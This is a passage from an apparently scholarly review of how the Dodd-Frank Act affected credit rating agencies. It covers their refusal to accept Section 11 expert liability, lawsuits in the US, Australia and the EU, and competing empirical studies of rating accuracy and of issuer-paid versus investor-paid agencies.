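Martha Coakley, then the attorney general of Massachusetts, argued in the March 2011 letter that the SEC had defeated the clear intent of Congress. Supporters and opponents of the repeal had both understood that it would make agencies liable, and the House had voted down an amendment to remove it. Coakley thought the SEC had better options. It could have waited for agencies and issuers to agree on a price for the extra risk, or registered new agencies willing to consent. If it believed the market couldn't cope, it could have proposed a formal exemption, which people could have challenged in court.

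In a no-action letter, SEC staff only state what they intend to recommend. The letter doesn't change the law or stop private investors from suing, so Coakley warned that issuers might still be liable for omitting ratings. But Partnoy found in 2017 that no investor had sued to challenge the arrangement and that Congress had done nothing about it.

Others see the episode as a warning that making forecasters liable for their mistakes may leave investors with fewer forecasts. *Dodd-Frank Act's Impact on Rating Agencies as the ABS Market Continues to Evolve* (2010), from the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes a little-noticed provision that "paralyzed" the market. On this view, the agencies had warned that they would withdraw if Congress exposed them to liability under Section 11, and they withdrew when it did.

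A careful agency has a defence even if its rating turns out badly wrong, so this liability isn't strict for experts, although people sometimes call it that. The Supreme Court narrowed the risk further in *Omnicare* (2015), a Section 11 case about a pharmacy company. It held that a sincere opinion isn't an untrue statement of fact merely because it proves mistaken, although it can mislead if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis. The agencies couldn't have foreseen that ruling in 2010, and they faced the burden of proving their own care.

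An agency might still refuse to consent, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose it earns $500,000 for rating a $1 billion deal and has a 1% chance of having to pay investors $100 million. Its expected cost is $1 million, twice the fee, so it would lose money on average by consenting unless it charged more.

The agency could charge $1.5 million. The extra $1 million is only 0.1% of the deal, which many issuers could afford, so Coakley's suggestion of letting the market set a price is reasonable. But bond losses tend to happen at the same time. If the agency rated 200 such deals a year and all the bad ones failed in a slump every 15 years, it would face 30 claims at once, totaling $3 billion, or ten years of fees from those deals even at the higher price. The agency would have had to save the extra income or buy insurance, and it might reasonably have wanted more than a few days to arrange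 either.

The freeze lasted only one day, so it is weak evidence about which side was right. The agencies had no reason to compromise once the SEC had removed the cost of refusing, and no small agency had time to win business by offering its consent. Partnoy admits that nobody knows whether the market would have shrunk. He takes the refusal as a sign that agencies sell regulatory approval instead of information, but even an agency with excellent analysts would turn down a large risk if it could collect the same fee without it.

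The episode shows how much bargaining power the agencies had. One rule made their ratings a required part of the sale, and another let them withhold consent, so four firms acting alike could force a regulator to choose between enforcing the new law and keeping the market working.

The agencies also kept their access to inside information. Regulation FD limits when companies can give private information to selected investors and market professionals, and it used to exempt disclosures to rating agencies. Section 939B required the SEC to remove that exemption. The SEC did so in September 2010, but noted in a footnote to its release that companies could still share private information with anyone who agreed to keep it confidential. According to Partnoy, the agencies adjusted their policies to meet this condition and continued as before.

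### What private suits achieved

With the Ford Credit letter in place, Section 933 was the main new legal tool for investors. Guo searched court records about five years after the Act and found no complaint that relied on the new pleading standard. One bank filed a complaint in Illinois in 2013 that referred to the agencies' duty to verify facts, and the court dismissed the case in 2015.

Guo suggests several reasons. The Supreme Court had made federal securities fraud suits less attractive in other ways, so investors turned to state law, where Section 933(b) doesn't apply. The deadline had passed for most federal fraud claims over ratings from before the crisis. The economy was also recovering, so fewer bonds were failing. This last reason matters most for judging the reform, because a law about failed ratings can be properly tested only in a slump, when more bonds fail.

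Moody's and Fitch also protected themselves by adding promises of reasonable investigation and verification to their published policies, in language close to the statute's. An investor would then need to find a specific case in which the agency had broken its promise, again without seeing the files. Guo doubts that agencies paid for much more checking, since the threat of a suit was so weak. Agencies preferred to rely on outside firms to check the loans. Since June 2015 those firms have had to certify their work on a standard form, so some of the legal risk may have moved to them.

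A count of lawsuits would also miss any agency that avoided trouble by giving lower ratings.

Investors did recover money over older ratings. In *Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank v. Morgan Stanley*, they sued over Cheyne Finance, an investment vehicle set up in 2005 whose debt had high ratings from Moody's and S&P. The evidence included a message in which Moody's lead analyst said there was "no actual data backing the current model assumptions". Judge Shira Scheindlin refused to treat the ratings as protected opinions and found enough evidence for a jury to conclude that the agencies hadn't believed their own ratings. The case settled in 2013 for a reported $225 million. This account comes from Partnoy, who advised the investors.

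CalPERS brought a similar suit in California in 2009. S&P settled for $125 million in 2015 and Moody's for $130 million in 2016, shortly before trial. Government cases produced larger settlements.

None of this shows that Dodd-Frank worked, because both suits concerned ratings from before the crisis and didn't depend on the Act. They were also slow and expensive, and succeeded partly because unusually damaging messages had survived. Partnoy knew of no major new private case against the large agencies since the Act. Carr (2018) is more hopeful for investors, arguing that courts were becoming less favourable to the agencies, even though the agencies had won many recent suits.

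The opinion defence also survived in part. Scheindlin suggested that the First Amendment might have protected the Cheyne ratings if the agencies had distributed them widely, as they do with ratings of large companies. An agency may therefore have its strongest defence for the ratings that the largest number of people rely on.

Investors in mortgage securities also argued that agencies had helped to design the securities and so were liable under Section 11 as underwriters, who don't need to have consented to be named. A federal appeals court in New York disagreed. According to Crowell & Moring's *Second Circuit Declines to Impose Securities Act Liability Against Rating Agencies*, the court called a rating the kind of expert opinion that Section 11's expert provision was meant for. But that provision applies only to experts who consent to be named, and the agencies refuse to consent.

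### Australia and the European Union

An Australian court went further than any of these American courts. In 2006 S&P gave a AAA rating to notes designed by the Dutch bank ABN AMRO. The notes were a leveraged bet on the credit of large companies, designed to increase the bet after losses. Local councils in New South Wales, including Bathurst Regional Council, bought the notes and lost more than 90% of their investment within about two years.

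In 2012 the Federal Court of Australia found that S&P had been negligent and that its rating was misleading. An appeal court upheld the result in 2014, in *ABN AMRO Bank NV v Bathurst Regional Council*. Although S&P had no contract with the councils, the courts held that it owed them a duty of care because it knew that investors like them would rely on the rating.

The Australian courts accepted that a rating is an opinion, but reasoned that by publishing a AAA rating, S&P was also telling investors that it had formed this opinion carefully and on reasonable grounds, which it hadn't. S&P had taken an important assumption about market volatility from ABN AMRO, the bank selling the notes, without working it out itself. The courts therefore held S&P liable for poor work rather than for a forecast that turned out wrong. S&P couldn't invoke the First Amendment in Australia, so the ruling is a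 limited guide to what an American court would do.

The European Union added a right to sue to its regulation on rating agencies in 2013. Article 35a lets investors and issuers claim damages if an agency breaks one of a long list of rules, intentionally or through gross negligence, and the breach affects a rating. An investor must also show that it relied on the rating reasonably and took due care. An inaccurate rating alone isn't grounds for a claim. The claimant has to supply detailed evidence of the breach, although courts must consider that much of it may be inside the agency. National law defines terms such as "gross negligence", so the same claim could succeed in one member state and fail in another.

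| Law | What makes the agency liable | Who has to prove it |
|---|---|---|
| US securities fraud, with Section 933(b) | Knowing or reckless failure to investigate or verify (pleading stage) | Investor |
| US expert liability, Section 11 | A misstatement in a filing that names the agency with its consent | Investor proves the misstatement, agency proves its care |
| Australian law in *Bathurst* | Negligence, or a misleading rating | Investor |
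| EU Article 35a | An intentional or grossly negligent breach that affected the rating | Investor or issuer |

Only Section 11 lets an agency decide whether the law applies to it. An agency can't avoid Article 35a by withholding a signature, yet the large agencies still rate European debt. They have also kept rating bonds for professional investors in Australia, though by 2010 they were refusing to provide ratings for products sold to the general public there. Liability therefore doesn't always drive forecasters away. But Article 35a is much harder for an investor to use than Section 11 would be, so the fact that the agencies accept the European rule doesn't show that they would have accepted the American one.

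## Before-and-after studies: did ratings become more accurate?

Few investors have got far with lawsuits under Dodd-Frank, but rating agencies' fear of being sued could still have changed their ratings. In the best-known study of this, Dimitrov and colleagues compared ratings of American corporate bonds before and after July 2010 and concluded that the Act had made them worse. Later researchers, using other periods and measures, found that ratings were stable or better in at least part of the same market.

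### Lower ratings and weaker reactions

Dimitrov and colleagues collected 26,625 rating announcements by Moody's, S&P and Fitch between January 2006 and May 2012. They counted upgrades, downgrades, first ratings and confirmations of existing ratings, and left out financial firms. Of the announcements, 18,606 came before the Act and 8,019 after it.

| | Before the Act | After the Act |
|---|---|---|
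| Average rating | about BB+ | about BBB- |
| False warnings, as a share of all announcements | 44.8% | 39.2% |
| Average fall in bond price on a downgrade | 1.023% | 0.654% |
| Median fall in bond price | 0.251% | 0.246% |
| Average fall in share price on a downgrade | 2.461% | 1.248% |
| Median fall in share price | 0.982% | 0.384% |
| Average size of a downgrade (bond-price sample) | 1.41 notches | 1.17 notches |

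In these raw figures, ratings rose slightly and false warnings became less common. But companies also had higher profits, less debt and steadier share prices after 2010, so their ratings should have improved anyway. Dimitrov and colleagues therefore estimated how ratings had changed for companies with similar finances. For such companies, the odds of a speculative-grade rating were 1.19 times as high after the Act as before it, and the odds of a false warning were 1.84 times as high.

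The 1.19 multiplier applies to the odds of a speculative-grade rating, not the probability, so a bond with a 45% chance of that rating before the Act would have about a 49% chance after it. False warnings increased much more, by about 14 percentage points for an average bond.

Investors also reacted less to downgrades, while their reaction to upgrades stayed about the same. Dimitrov and colleagues take all this as support for their "reputation" hypothesis, that agencies downgrade companies partly to protect themselves.

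Moody's and S&P should feel this pressure most where they have the most future income to lose. Dimitrov and colleagues assume these are the industries where Fitch competes least. In the quarter of the sample with the lowest Fitch share, the odds of a speculative-grade rating were 2.27 times as high after the Act as before, and the odds of a false warning were 8.21 times as high. Bond prices there fell by an average of 1.485% on a downgrade before the Act and 0.402% after it. In the other industries, neither rating levels nor average bond-price reactions changed significantly, and the odds of a false warning were 1.35 times as high after the Act.

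### How a perfect agency gives 960 false warnings

Suppose an agency rates 1,000 bonds speculative grade and expects 4% of them to default within a year. If 40 default, the forecast was exactly right, but the other 960 count as false warnings because they did not default that year.

The number can also move for reasons that have nothing to do with accuracy.

| What happens | Speculative-grade bonds | Defaults | False warnings |
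|---|---|---|---|
| The forecast is exactly right | 1,000 | 40 | 960 |
| Same ratings, stronger economy | 1,000 | 20 | 980 |
| The agency also downgrades 100 bonds whose risk has risen to 4% | 1,100 | 44 | 1,056 |
| The agency instead downgrades 100 sound bonds out of caution | 1,100 | 40 | 1,060 |

The 100 justified downgrades add 96 false warnings and the 100 needless ones add 100, so a researcher who counted only false warnings could hardly tell an agency that downgrades carefully from one that downgrades out of fear.

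Few speculative-grade bonds default within a year, so nearly every speculative-grade rating counts as a false warning. The rise in false warnings therefore mostly repeats the finding that ratings were lower, and adds little evidence that the lower ratings were wrong. The two groups of ratings are nearly identical, yet in industries with little competition from Fitch, the odds of a speculative-grade rating roughly doubled while the odds of a false warning rose eightfold. The two calculations use different statistical models and controls, so the size of the effect seems to depend heavily on those choices.

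Dimitrov and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict. They got similar results when they allowed two years for a default, and when they counted only ratings of B+ or lower. But allowing more time makes the definition only a little less strict, because in S&P's records about 90% of BB companies don't default even within ten years.

The opposite error, an investment-grade rating on a bond that soon defaults, never occurs in their sample, so they couldn't test whether the Act had made agencies better at spotting failures, which was what Congress wanted. An agency that rated every bond investment grade would give no false warnings and would therefore score perfectly on this measure.

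A fairer test would compare default rates within each grade. If agencies had become too cautious, BB bonds would default less often than they used to in similar economic conditions. Dimitrov and colleagues considered checking ratings against default risks estimated from market prices, but decided against it because nobody knows which probability a given grade should correspond to. Because the agencies refuse to assign default probabilities to their grades, both excessive caution and inflated ratings are hard to prove.

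### A crash in the "before" period

The period before the Act includes the worst of the financial crisis. Of the 2,170 downgrades in that period with bond-price data, 1,052 date from 2008 and 2009. Bond prices were very volatile in those years, so price reactions to downgrades would probably have shrunk afterwards with or without the Act.

The medians support this suspicion for bonds. The median fall on a downgrade was almost the same before and after the Act, so the average must have shrunk because very large falls became rarer or smaller. Downgrades also covered fewer notches after the Act. The average fall in bond prices per notch shrank by 23%, from about 0.73% to 0.56%, compared with 36% before adjusting for notches. The evidence from share prices is stronger, because the median reaction also shrank.

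Dimitrov and colleagues checked in several ways whether the recession could explain their results. When they controlled for economic output, stock-market returns and analysts' profit forecasts, the results for rating levels and false warnings stayed much the same. They also repeated the study around the 2001 recession. Ratings fell and false warnings rose after that recession too, years before the Dodd-Frank Act. The agencies had just been criticised over Enron, so public anger may have made them stricter both times. If so, the effect can occur without a new liability law.

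Two of the changes found after Dodd-Frank did not appear after 2001. Share-price reactions stayed about the same, and the increase in caution was no greater where Fitch had a small market share. These differences are the main evidence against Dodd-Frank, but the group with little Fitch competition includes only 148 bond downgrades and 79 share-price reactions from after the Act. The recession before the Act may also have been unusual for that group's industries. In 2006 Fitch's share was lowest in consumer durables, which includes cars, and carmakers suffered far more in 2008 than in 2001.

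Another check moved the start of the "after" period. If agencies were responding to the Act, the effect should grow as the Act became more certain to pass.

| Assumed start of the new regime | Odds of a false warning compared with before |
|---|---|
| July 2009, when a first, limited bill appeared | no significant change |
| December 2009, when the main provisions appeared | 1.42 times |
| July 2010, when the Act became law | 1.84 times |
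| May 2011, when the SEC proposed detailed rules | 2.19 times |

The estimates grow as the starting date moves later, but a slow trend with another cause would produce the same pattern, because a later starting date leaves out more of the early years. The estimate for false warnings was higher for May 2011 than for July 2010, even though the Act had been law for ten months by then. The effect on rating levels was largest for July 2010, which is more consistent with the Act being the cause.

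### The case that ratings improved

The accounting researcher Ed deHaan reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings* (2016). The paper also covers non-financial companies, but it treats the crisis as a separate period and compares the years before it with the years after. The main sample has 130,654 observations, each of which is one agency's rating of one bond in one year.

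| | January 2004 – June 2007 | July 2009 – 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| False warnings, as a share of bonds that didn't default | 41.5% | 33.7% |
| Missed defaults (investment grade a year earlier), as a share of defaults | 27.1% | 0% |
| Ranking accuracy, where 0.5 is chance and about 1 is perfect | 0.782 | 0.923 |
| Bonds cut by more than three notches in a year | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| Average rating one year before default | between B and B+ | about CCC+ |

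For comparable bonds and companies, the odds of a false warning were about 26% lower after the crisis than before it. Agencies also downgraded failing companies earlier.

Ranking accuracy is the most useful of these measures because both kinds of error lower it. Like S&P's Gini ratio, it measures how concentrated defaults are among the lowest-rated bonds.

The improvement is less impressive if ratings were unusually inaccurate to begin with. Converted to Gini ratios, deHaan's scores are about 57% before the crisis and 85% after it, compared with S&P's long-run average of about 83%. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because S&P counts companies and deHaan counts bonds, but they suggest that ratings had returned to normal after a few poor years. The 27.1% missed-default rate may also exaggerate the change. It represents about 82 of 303 ratings, and because each agency's rating of each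 bond counts separately, a few bankrupt companies with many bonds could account for most of the 82.

Dodd-Frank can't have caused most of this improvement. Ranking accuracy had already reached 0.930 and missed defaults had fallen to zero in the period from July 2007 to June 2009, which ended a year before the Act passed. deHaan credits public criticism and regulatory pressure, which began with the first mass downgrades of mortgage securities in July 2007. Some of the improvement could also be luck, if the companies that failed in the recession happened to be ones the agencies already rated poorly.

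Lenders, meanwhile, relied on ratings less. In deHaan's sample of 4,022 corporate loans, a rating one notch higher went with an interest margin (the extra interest a company pays above a benchmark rate) about 11% lower before the crisis, but only about 4% lower afterwards. Among loans whose interest rate varied with the borrower's condition, the share that used credit ratings to measure that condition fell by about three percentage points. Lenders didn't reduce their use of a risk score based on company accounts, so they hadn't simply lost faith in public information.

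deHaan's explanation is that the mortgage scandal damaged the agencies' reputation for everything they did, since corporate and mortgage ratings carried the same brand names and the same letters. Investors would then react less to a downgrade even if downgrades had become more accurate. This offers another reading of the weaker price reactions that Dimitrov and colleagues found. It also fits a partial recovery in lenders' use of ratings from July 2011, after several years of good performance.

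One of deHaan's tests supports this explanation less than it appears to. Critics had blamed Fitch less than its rivals, so deHaan expected lenders to lose less trust in Fitch. The link between ratings and loan margins did weaken less for Fitch in absolute terms, but Fitch's link had been weak to begin with. Proportionally, the link fell by more than three quarters for Fitch and by about two thirds for S&P and Moody's.

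### Why the two studies disagree

The raw share of false warnings fell in both studies. They disagree about how far it should have fallen, given that companies were healthier.

The results depend partly on the comparison period. deHaan compares the recovery with a boom, while Dimitrov and colleagues compare it with a mixture of boom and crash. Dimitrov and colleagues also assume that ratings respond to share-price volatility, which fell from 2.9% to 2.1% a day. By their estimates, that fall alone should have reduced the odds of a false warning by about a fifth. But agencies that rate "through the business cycle" would seem too generous during the panic and too strict afterwards, even if their standards stayed the same.

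This can explain only part of the gap. deHaan reports that adding volatility and economic conditions left most results unchanged, and that corporate ratings still looked no worse when the crisis period ran until the day the Act was signed. The choice of ratings is not the deciding factor either. deHaan's main sample includes ratings that agencies had not acted on for years, whereas Dimitrov and colleagues use only announcements. But false warnings also fell in deHaan's second sample, which consisted of announcements.

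DeHaan's study provides better evidence on accuracy because it covers missed defaults and how well ratings rank companies, as well as false warnings. The two studies largely agree that ratings became stricter. In deHaan's main sample, ratings for comparable companies were about a third of a notch lower after the crisis. Slightly lower ratings that rank companies better are consistent with agencies correcting earlier inflated ratings, and don't imply that ratings became less informative.

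### Simple companies and complex ones

*Regulation, Asset Complexity, and the Informativeness of Credit Ratings*, by Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam, also separates the crisis from the years before it. It uses 1,180 rating events between January 2003 and May 2014 to measure how far prices moved on downgrades. Reactions were weak before the crisis, strongest during it and somewhere in between after the Act, at least for simple companies. A study that combines the first two periods can therefore find that reactions weakened after the Act, even if they were stronger than before the crisis.

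An earlier draft by Jankowitsch and colleagues reports that when a non-financial company was downgraded, its bond prices fell by an average of 0.70% before the crisis and 1.10% after the Act. For financial firms, which are harder to analyse, the fall shrank from 0.45% to 0.24%.

The later version adds two more measures of complexity, the number of businesses a company runs and the number of places it operates in. On all three measures, downgrades became more informative for simple companies, with no significant change for complex ones. This fits Opp and colleagues' theory, in which removing ratings from regulation may not help where research is expensive.

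Jankowitsch and colleagues tested this explanation further by looking at who owned the bonds. After the Act, insurers and mutual funds still had to use ratings for capital rules or investment mandates. The improvement came mainly from bonds that these investors held little of. Since the threat of lawsuits was the same whoever owned the bond, this suggests that removing ratings from regulation had more effect than that threat.

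There is also some evidence of excessive caution. In the draft, market prices moved ahead of upgrades more often after the Act than before, so agencies seem to have become slower to upgrade. An agency that fears being sued for optimistic ratings would behave this way.

### Favours that survived the reforms

An agency's ratings can become more accurate on average while it still favours certain clients. Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, looked for favouritism in loans whose interest rate depends on the borrower's credit rating, a market of about $900 billion. When an agency downgrades one of these borrowers, its own customer pays more interest.

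Disney took out a loan facility of this kind in 2005, for up to $2.25 billion. A downgrade from A+ to A would have left its interest rate unchanged, but a further cut to A- would have added 0.01 percentage points, or up to $225,000 a year. Because the rate increase in these contracts varies from one downgrade to the next, Herpfer and Maturana could compare the same borrower, under the same loan, at times when its next downgrade would raise its interest costs by different amounts.

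Agencies downgraded borrowers less often when a downgrade would cost the borrower more. A one-standard-deviation increase in that cost reduced the chance of a downgrade by 0.67 percentage points a quarter, or 26% of the average rate. The effect was stronger for more profitable clients, and when the agency's own rating determined the interest rate. Rating shopping can't easily explain this, because the borrower had already chosen its agencies. Herpfer and Maturana also looked at companies hit by a collapse in commodity prices, whose troubles were hard to hide, and found the same effect.

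The pattern stayed largely stable from 2001 to 2016, so neither the crisis nor the Dodd-Frank Act seems to have ended it. Government settlements with the agencies made no detectable difference either. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that fear of lawsuits had made agencies harsh towards everybody. It doesn't contradict the evidence of slightly stricter ratings, though, because an agency could lower all its ratings by a third of a notch and still favor its best clients.

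The banks that made the loans apparently knew about the problem, since they charged higher interest where the conflict was worse. They also sold those loans more often and more quickly. The buyers were funds that demanded much less compensation for the same risk, and the investors with the least information bore most of the cost.

### Less borrowing and fewer third opinions

Companies also changed their behaviour. Sharma, Adhikari and colleagues (2022), in *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd–Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk*, compared low-rated companies with similar unrated ones, which went through the same recovery but had no rating to lose. After the Act, the low-rated companies significantly reduced their borrowing and investment compared with the unrated ones. Sharma and colleagues conclude that fear of an undeserved downgrade held companies back whatever their real quality.

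The comparison group makes this a stronger design than a simple before-and-after study. The explanation is less secure because it relies on earlier findings that the Act made undeserved downgrades more likely. If ratings had instead become more accurate, some of these companies might have cut investment because they could no longer count on a generous rating. Lower investment also isn't necessarily a loss, since the companies may have given up the kind of risky project that Goldstein and Huang warn about.

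*The Game Changer* (Huang, Svec and Wu, 2021) examines how many agencies companies hired to rate their bonds. Its sample is 1,283 new corporate bonds from 2006 to 2015, all rated by both Moody's and S&P. In 2005, Lehman Brothers adopted a rule for its bond indexes that used the lower rating for bonds with two ratings and the middle rating for bonds with three. A bond rated BBB- by S&P and Ba1 by Moody's therefore counted as speculative grade. If the company then hired Fitch, a BBB- would make the bond investment grade, while a BB+ would leave its classification unchanged.

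A better rating could save a bond issuer a lot of money. *The Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on the Informational Content*, an unsigned working paper, cites an estimate by Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann (2012) for bonds whose grade depended on Fitch's rating. Bonds that Fitch put in investment grade paid 0.41 percentage points less interest than bonds that it left in speculative grade. On a $500 million bond, that is about $2 million a year.

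After the Act, companies asked for a third rating less often, especially when they were close to the investment-grade line. Fitch's deciding rating also had much less effect on interest rates. Huang and colleagues attribute both changes to the removal of ratings from regulation, which made the investment-grade label less valuable. If they are right, companies had sought Fitch's rating partly to satisfy regulations. But most of the change could also have occurred because fear of liability made Fitch less willing to give favourable ratings, an explanation that they list among those to rule out.

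The unsigned paper also finds that Moody's and S&P disagreed more often about new bonds after the Act. It suggests that the agencies had lost access to companies' private information when the SEC ended their exemption from Regulation FD. That seems doubtful, since Partnoy says they kept their access. More disagreement might be a good sign if it means that the agencies had stopped copying each other.

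### Which reform, and which ratings?

Hardly any of this evidence concerns the standard performance statistics, because the SEC adopted the common tables for them in August 2014, after the data in these studies end. The data used by Dimitrov and colleagues end in May 2012, deHaan's in 2013, and those of Jankowitsch and colleagues in May 2014. A study that starts the new regime in July 2010 doesn't test the older disclosure rules either, because they took effect between 2007 and 2009 and so fall in its "before" period.

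Liability is hard to isolate too. Easier fraud claims, wider SEC powers and yearly inspections came with the Act or soon afterwards, and regulators removed ratings from their rules over the next few years. Dimitrov and colleagues attribute their results mainly to legal and regulatory penalties, and Jankowitsch and colleagues attribute much of theirs to the change in regulation, but both sets of changes affected the same bonds in the same years. To separate them, a researcher would need ratings subject to only one of them. Expert liability under Section 11 might have allowed this comparison if agencies had consented to it for some bonds and not others, but they refused for nearly all.

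Almost all these studies cover ordinary corporate debt, which is the bigger gap in the evidence. The ratings that failed in 2007 and 2008 were on mortgage securities and CDOs. Separate departments produced those ratings, and the agencies had about ten years of experience with such products, compared with a century of rating companies. deHaan found no general decline in the accuracy of corporate ratings during the crisis, so the reforms had less to correct. Corporate bonds are also the debt whose ratings investors can most easily check against published accounts.

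Dimitrov and colleagues didn't study structured finance, and they warn that their results may not apply to it. They left it out because the private market for mortgage securities had collapsed, the Federal Reserve was intervening heavily, and the government had taken control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two of the largest issuers. There were few new ratings to compare with the old ones, and those few came from a very different market.

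Europe's market for asset-backed securities offers a partial substitute. *The Impact of Regulatory Changes on Rating Shopping and Rating Catering Behavior* (Karimov, Kara and colleagues) examined 12,469 tranches issued between 1998 and 2018. It looked for signs of rating shopping and of catering, which is an agency's willingness to inflate a rating for a client, in the interest that investors demanded at issue. The results suggest that catering was no longer a visible problem after the reforms. But European agencies faced different rules, including a right to sue them under Article 35a. The issuers and investors who stayed in the market after the crash may also have been more careful than those who left, in which case ratings could have improved without any new law.

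## Comparisons across agencies: who pays and how many compete

Studies that compare ratings from before and after Dodd-Frank have to account for the economic recovery. Comparing two agencies' ratings of the same bond in the same month avoids much of this problem, because both agencies face the same economy. If issuers pay one agency and investors pay the other, a difference in their ratings may be due to who pays. Researchers have also compared industries where the large agencies faced more competition with industries where they faced less.

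The most useful comparisons between agencies look at what happened to borrowers as well as at the ratings, because a gap between two ratings doesn't show which agency is right. Suppose S&P rates 500 companies BBB and an investor-paid agency rates the same companies BB. On S&P's long-run figures, about 14 of the companies should default within ten years if BBB is right, and about 52 if BB is right. The number that default therefore helps show whether S&P was too generous or its rival too harsh.

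### S&P starts charging issuers

Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and S&P did so in July 1974. For about four years, both agencies rated the same bonds, but issuers paid only Moody's. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P's switch, Moody's ratings were higher than S&P's. Afterwards, S&P's ratings rose until the difference disappeared.

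Moody's is a good benchmark because it charged issuers throughout the period. A stronger economy should have lifted both agencies' ratings, but S&P's rose relative to Moody's. The average increase was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that the increase reduced the interest rate by about 0.10 percentage points. This saved $51,000 a year, which implies a bond of about $50 million.

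According to Jiang and colleagues, S&P raised its ratings only for bonds likely to bring in higher fees and for bonds of lower credit quality, whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. This is stronger evidence of a conflict of interest than the average increase, because a general change in S&P's methods would probably have affected other bonds too.

But the higher ratings might also have been more accurate, because an issuer that hires an agency has a reason to show it budgets and plans that outsiders never see. Bonsall's *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) covers the switches by both Moody's and S&P, and finds that the issuer-paid agency's ratings became more accurate and timely at predicting default relative to the investor-paid agency's. When the issuer-paid agency was more optimistic, the company tended to earn higher profits later. Bonsall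 concludes that the optimism found by Jiang and colleagues came from better information.

Better information alone doesn't explain why ratings rose on average. Private information includes bad news as well as good, so it should lower some ratings and raise others. The average would rise only if S&P had been too harsh when it knew less, or if issuers mainly passed on good news. Still, Bonsall's test uses actual defaults, and a study of rating levels can't substitute for that evidence. The two findings are compatible, because an agency can learn more about its clients and still inflate their ratings.

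### Agencies that charge investors

A more recent paper, *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2013), favours the investor-paid agency in its comparison. Moody's, which issuers pay, changed its ratings less often than Rapid Ratings, which charges subscribers, but was slower to identify companies at risk of default.

Moody's may have changed its ratings slowly on purpose, because some of its readers wanted stable ratings. A fund that has to sell a bond after a downgrade, for example, doesn't want the rating to change with every bad quarter. Cornaggia and Cornaggia adjusted for Moody's preference for stability and found that it still lagged behind Rapid Ratings. Rapid Ratings also ranked companies more accurately by default risk. Uniformly generous grades at Moody's can't explain that result, because they wouldn't change the order in which it ranked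 companies. But the study compares only two firms, and their methods may have differed for reasons unrelated to who paid them.

Several researchers have used Egan-Jones as the investor-paid agency because it grades companies on the same kind of letter scale as S&P. According to a summary by the Mike Ilitch School of Business, Francesca Toscano's *Does the Dodd-Frank Act Reduce the Conflict of Interests of Credit Rating Agencies?* finds that S&P's ratings were lower than Egan-Jones's after the Act. The gap was larger for companies that were big, had large bond issues or were performing badly.

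Toscano's result fits an agency that was most careful where a mistake would attract the most attention. An agency trying to please its best customers would have been more generous to companies that issue a lot of debt. The result is hard to reconcile with Herpfer and Maturana's finding that agencies kept sparing profitable clients from costly downgrades. Both could be true if S&P graded large companies strictly in general but hesitated over downgrades that would raise a client's interest bill.

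Toscano also concludes that S&P became more accurate than Egan-Jones, because S&P made fewer large rating changes and reversed itself less often. But these are measures of stability, and an agency that never changed a rating would score perfectly on both even if half its AAA companies went bankrupt. They do suggest that S&P didn't lower its ratings out of panic, since an agency that had downgraded sound companies would later have had to upgrade many of them.

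A study of accounting fraud most directly challenges the idea that issuer payment makes ratings worse. Allen Huang, Pepa Kraft and Shiheng Wang examined 177 frauds between 1999 and 2018, drawn from SEC enforcement releases and settled class actions, at companies rated by both S&P and Egan-Jones. On average, S&P took its first negative action, such as a downgrade, 83 to 121 days before Egan-Jones did.

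The researchers also tested whether the ratings improved a statistical model that already used share prices, short selling, analysts' recommendations and other warning signs.

| Model | Companies classified correctly | Honest companies flagged as frauds | Frauds missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ratings | 54% | 46% | 38% |
| With S&P's negative actions | 56.5% | 43.5% | 36.2% |
| With Egan-Jones's negative actions | 55% | 45% | 38.8% |

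S&P's ratings helped more, but the improvement was small. Among 1,000 companies, 20 of them frauds, the model without ratings would catch 12 frauds and flag about 451 honest companies. With S&P's ratings, it would catch 13 and flag about 426 honest companies. An investor couldn't rely on either version alone. S&P's lead of about three to four months is more useful, because an investor who sold on its first downgrade would have got out earlier.

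According to Huang and Wang, S&P's warnings of fraud improved after 2008 and Egan-Jones's didn't. They credit the greater liability and scrutiny that came with Dodd-Frank. But investors could sue Egan-Jones under Dodd-Frank too, so the law explains the difference only if S&P had more to fear from it. That is plausible, since S&P had rated the mortgage securities and had much more money to pay in damages.

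### Payment and private access

Companies usually sign confidentiality agreements with the agencies they hire. S&P's analysts can then read budgets, forecasts and loan agreements, visit the company's sites and question its senior managers in person. Companies rarely hand over evidence of fraud, but Huang and Wang suggest that managers' tone of voice and facial expressions in these meetings can alert an analyst to it.

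S&P may therefore have spotted frauds earlier despite its conflict of interest. Comparing S&P with Egan-Jones can't separate the effect of the fee from the effect of the documents, because S&P receives both under the same contract. Huang and Wang propose requiring companies to show certain private information to every agency under controlled conditions. If Egan-Jones then spotted frauds as early as S&P, S&P's lead would more likely have come from its access to that information.

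Access to companies' private information may also be worth less than it was. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Dodd-Frank's Revision to Reg FD Affects the Timing of Credit Rating* (2017) argues that, since the agencies lost their exemption from Regulation FD, companies have become more likely to withhold bad private news than good, because managers hope that later profits will offset it. An agency that depends on the company's fees may not press for the bad news. Issuer-paid ratings would then be too optimistic even if the analysts were honest. This is hard to reconcile with S&P's better record on fraud after 2008, unless S&P was making better use of less information.

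Egan-Jones is also an imperfect example of an investor-paid agency. In 2013 White counted it among the agencies that charged only subscribers, but it takes fees from issuers in some lines of business, including private credit. It is far smaller than S&P and has fewer analysts for each company. A late downgrade by Egan-Jones might reflect its size, its lack of access or, in recent years, its own conflicts. S&P's 1974 switch is a better test of how payment affects ratings because the firm and its rival stayed the same, though the new contracts may have improved S&P's access.

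### A third large agency

Politicians and investors often suggest more competition as a remedy for bad ratings. Fitch's growth in the corporate bond market provided a test of this. Fitch was a small agency until new managers recapitalised it in 1989, and it then grew through mergers and its own sales. In the median industry, it issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007.

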